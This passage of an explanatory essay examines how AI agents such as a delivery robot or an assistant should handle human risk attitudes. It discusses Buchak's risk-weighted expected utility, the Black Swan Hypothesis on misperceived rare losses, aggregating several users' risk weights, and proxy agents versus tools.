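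Lipman and colleagues also think some of what the correction removes may deserve to be restored. Loss aversion may reflect that losses hurt more than gains please. They suggest that analysts remove loss aversion when measuring how people value health, and that policymakers then decide openly whether to add a premium for preventing losses. A robot's designer could likewise set the collision at −190 and add a separate safety margin. People could then see the margin and argue about its size, which is harder when it is hidden inside a weighting curve.

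### When weighting by rank is reasonable

The case for correction depends on expected utility being the right standard. Bleichrodt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and decision analysts commonly share it. But the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in her 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*, that a person can violate expected utility without being irrational. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak considers maximizing expected utility one rational way to choose, but not the only one.

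Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, objects that expected utility considers each outcome separately, which leaves no room for caring about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst outcome. Two people can want the same things equally and agree on every probability, and one can still think it wiser to secure a moderate result than to leave a very good one to chance, without either of them misperceiving anything.

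*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes how she represents this. The outcomes are listed from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, and a plan scores

u₁ + Σ r(chance of getting at least uⱼ) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁).

The risk function r rises continuously from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected utility. The arithmetic is the same as for the rank-dependent measures described earlier, so the polynomial curve would qualify as a risk function. But the interpretation differs, because here the probabilities are the person's actual beliefs, and r expresses how much she cares about the chance of doing better than the worst case.

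For example, if r(p) = p², the score is the average result of the worse of two independent runs. On the robot's fast route, the probability that both runs avoid a collision is 0.99², or 98.01%, so the score is 0.9801 × 10 + 0.0199 × (−190), or about 6.0. The slow route scores 7, so it is preferred. This attitude is easy to understand and doesn't require misjudging the odds.

It also underweights long shots. A 1% chance of the best prize gets a weight of 0.01%, whereas the polynomial curve gives it 2.4%. Someone can therefore accept Buchak's argument for caution and still think that overweighting windfalls is a mistake, although her conditions on r allow such overweighting.

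*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) agrees that expected utility is too strict, but objects that Buchak's theory violates Betweenness, the condition that someone who likes two options equally should like a random choice between them just as much. With r(p) = p², a sure 1 and an even chance of 4 or nothing both score 1. A coin toss between them gives a 75% chance of at least 1 and a 25% chance of 4, which scores 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. Someone with this r would therefore pay to avoid the toss, despite liking both options equally. The polynomial curve can violate the condition in the other direction, which is why the robot's score rose when it mixed its routes.

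A defender of Buchak could reply that the coin removes the guarantee that made the sure option attractive. That reply is fair if the person was about to take the sure 1, but less so if they were going to gamble anyway.

In the same paper, Clatterbuck and colleagues object that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's theory lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. Many people seem to become more careful when more is at stake. The paper cites a 1980 study by Binswanger, who offered farmers in India lotteries, some worth more than a month's income. The farmers' risk aversion increased with the size of the payoffs.

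The choice of route can also depend on whether we evaluate one trip or many. Over 1,000 trips, the slow route returns 7,000, while the fast route averages 8,000 with a standard deviation of about 630. If we apply r(p) = p² to the total, the fast route scores roughly 7,650 and ranks above the slow route, although it ranks below it for a single trip. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the same conflict in saving for retirement. In a broker's comparison for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into $389,519 and an aggressive one into $892,028, but the aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one. An adviser who follows a client's caution about each investment may leave her with less in retirement, though she may also be anxious about having too little then. The weighting curve doesn't determine whether a "gamble" means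 one trip or a year of them, so the theory needs a separate rule for this.

### The Black Swan Hypothesis

A black swan is a rare event with very bad consequences, which engineers usually attribute to an unexpected change in the world. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that black swans can also happen in a world that never changes, because people misperceive how likely and how bad some events are. They hope that algorithms will learn to correct these misperceptions, whereas Leqi and colleagues put a human weighting curve into a learning system's objective.

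Three Markov decision processes describe the problem. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

- The **ground-truth process** contains the real probabilities and rewards.
- The **human process** has the same states and actions, but a weighting function distorts how often each combination of state and action occurs, and an outcome-value function distorts its reward.
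- The **human-estimation process** is what the agent works out from its experience, which is already distorted.

As the agent collects more data, its estimates approach the process as people perceive it rather than the true process. For example, if a robot's software records every collision as a near miss, more data will make its estimate of the wrong penalty more precise.

Lee and colleagues define a black swan in an unchanging world as a combination of state and action that meets two conditions. People must underestimate the loss by more than a set amount C, and they must give no weight to the event even though its true probability is above zero, but below a small limit ε. Suppose C is 40 and ε is 1.2%. If the robot's operator thinks of a collision as a loss of 50 when it is a loss of 200, and treats its 1% chance as impossible, then crossing the square is a black swan for him.

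Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the gap between a policy's value in the human process and its true value. Apart from an unspecified constant, the bound is

[(R_max − R_bs) × ε_min − R_bs × ε] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max².

R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs is the loss beyond which the distortion exceeds C, and ε_min is the lowest probability of any black swan. With R_max at 200, R_bs at 50 and ε_min at 1%, the bracket is 0.9 and the whole expression is 0.135. The bound rises when people understate losses by more, when more losses are large enough to count, or when the rarest black swan becomes more likely.

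The bound is informative only if the bracket is positive. Since ε_min can't exceed ε, this requires R_bs to be less than half of R_max. In this example R_bs is at least 100, so the bound would be uninformative.

The bound also measures the error in someone's estimate of a policy's value, not how badly she will choose. If she overlooks the same 1% risk on two routes, she overvalues both by the same amount and may still pick the better one. Lee and colleagues introduce the theorem as quantifying an "inevitable deviation from the real-world optimal policy", but the theorem doesn't show that the policy will change.

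### Underweighting and false beliefs

Lee and colleagues present their distortions as taken from CPT, but their weighting curve for losses underweights rare losses and overweights common ones. Tversky and Kahneman's CPT curves, by contrast, overweight rare extremes for both gains and losses, so someone who followed them would prepare too much for a rare disaster.

People do underweight rare outcomes, especially when they learn the odds from experience. But a customer who has watched 20 trips without a collision may simply believe that collisions don't happen.

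That seems closer to what Lee and colleagues have in mind. In an appendix, they define irrationality as rational behaviour based on a false belief. In their examples, someone in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident may underestimate the risk, while news coverage of plane crashes can make people overestimate the risk of flying.

Their opening example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed within 72 hours. They say that only investors' perception of the bank changed during that time. But Lehman is a poor example of an unchanging environment, because an investor in a failing bank has to worry about whether other investors will withdraw their money, so their perceptions are part of her environment.

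The hypothesis therefore gives good reason to correct false beliefs, and someone who favours deference can accept doing so. It gives much less reason to remove a decision weight that a well-informed customer wants to keep.

### Why one-step problems show no gap

Lee and colleagues prove that misperception never changes the best choice in a problem with only one step. This looks wrong, because their own illustration of CPT is a single decision about insurance. A person can pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and Lee and colleagues say most people would pay, even though the expected loss is only 10.

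This happens because, in the model, each action in a given state has a fixed reward, and chance only determines the next state. When there is just one step, the next state doesn't matter, so the person is choosing between known amounts. An outcome-value function that never decreases doesn't change which amount is largest, and the weighting function has no effect because the rewards are certain.

Insurance involves a gamble, which Lee and colleagues model as a two-step problem with three states, one for paying the premium, one for suffering the loss and one for neither. They prove that the best choice can change in a problem of this size, so the example is consistent with their theorem. But their suggestion that a short horizon may reduce the influence of human irrationality depends largely on this way of counting steps. If a single action could have a random reward, probability weighting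 could also reverse a one-step choice.

They also claim that with only two states, the best choice never changes, however many steps there are. The proof omits differences between the actions' immediate rewards, so it works only if every action in a state earns the same reward. Insurance is a counterexample if the person pays the premium straight away, because the only states needed are "loss" and "no loss". If she gives the loss a weight of 2.4%, refusing insurance scores about −24 and buying it scores −15, so she buys it. With undistorted probabilities, refusing scores −10, so she doesn't.

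This reversal occurs only if the person overweights the 1% chance. With Lee and colleagues' curve, the person underweights it and refuses the insurance. Refusing is also the best choice on average, so their example shows no mistake under their own assumptions. If the premium were 5 instead of 15, the insurance would be worth buying, and someone who ignored the 1% chance would wrongly refuse it.

### Predicting a person or acting like one

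A system can model how people perceive outcomes without adopting that perception itself. Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking robot used CPT only to predict its partner. Similarly, Bleichrodt and colleagues use prospect theory to explain a person's answers but not to choose for her. In Lepel and Barakat's method, however, the agent tries to maximize the CPT value.

A model of how people perceive outcomes needs different evidence depending on whether a system uses it to predict people's choices or as its own objective. A designer can check the model against what people do next, and replace it if its predictions are wrong. But accurate predictions don't show that the model is a good objective, because it may reproduce mistakes that the system should avoid.

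When the insurance premium is 15, an assistant that maximizes its user's CPT value, with a weight of 2.4% on the loss, buys the policy. An assistant that only predicts she would buy it can first tell her that the policy costs 5 more than her expected loss and let her decide whether the peace of mind is worth it. An insurance company could use the same prediction to raise the premium to 23, so better predictions help her only if the system making them works for her.

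The robot may need to model both the risk a person perceives and the true risk. A nervous pedestrian's perception of the danger, even if mistaken, can help the robot predict whether she will stop or run. When the robot decides how close to pass, it should use the best available estimate of the true risk of hitting her, because copying an overconfident pedestrian's view of the risk would put that pedestrian in more danger.

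### Whose perception counts?

People weight risks differently, and some decisions have to serve several people at once. Suppose three customers share a delivery. They all value a collision at −190, but they weight its 1% probability as 1%, 1.4% and 3%. The slow route scores higher for any weight above 1.5%.

| Rule for combining the customers | Weight used | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1.8% | slow |
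| Median weight | 1.4% | fast |
| Most cautious customer | 3% | slow |

A majority vote would also choose the fast route. A designer who fits one curve to everyone's choices is using a rule like this, perhaps without noticing. The curve may not describe any of the customers.

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak argued in 2017 that when we choose for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we ethically have to use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In the example, two customers would then wait longer for the sake of the third. The rule depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. If giving a 1% risk a weight of 3% is acceptable, we still need to know whether a weight of 10% or 50% is too, because without a limit a single very anxious customer could decide for everyone.

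The case for adopting customers' rankings was that customers have to live with the outcome, but a collision mainly injures a pedestrian, who didn't order anything. With these figures, 1,000 fast trips injure ten people on average. A customer who gives that risk no weight has no right to accept it on behalf of pedestrians.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore include developers and society in their account of alignment, and consider limits on the risk attitudes an agent may copy. A driverless car, for instance, shouldn't imitate an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. For the delivery robot, the obvious limit is a maximum collision rate that applies regardless of the customer's weighting curve.

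### Matching an agent to its user

How closely an agent should match its user depends on its job. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy represents its user, for example by sending e-mails and arranging meetings in her name, so it should act as she would and copy her attitude to risk. A tool only has to get her good results, so its developers can choose its attitude to risk, as fund managers do when they offer a conservative and an aggressive fund.

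Several designs fall between adopting people's misperceptions and correcting for them. An agent could copy its user's attitude to risk within set limits, or start with a default attitude and adjust it partway towards hers. Developers could also make an agent more cautious when the stakes are higher, such as when it handles a large investment rather than a restaurant booking.

An agent has to learn a user's attitude to risk before it can copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider imitating her behaviour, taking direct instructions from her and using models trained on her preferences. They warn that hypothetical choices between gambles don't predict actual choices. They also advise against assuming that any formal theory of risk is true when fitting an agent to its user. A simulation by Tung and colleagues supports this advice, because a wrong assumption about the users made a learner perform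 worse.

Letting customers choose from a menu avoids much of the difficulty. The robot's app could offer a 10-minute and a 13-minute delivery and show the accident record of each. The designer then doesn't have to estimate a weighting curve or decide whether it contains a mistake. The app's wording may still influence the choice, and the operator has to make sure that every option is safe enough for the people in the square, which rules out a route that hits a pedestrian once in a hundred trips.
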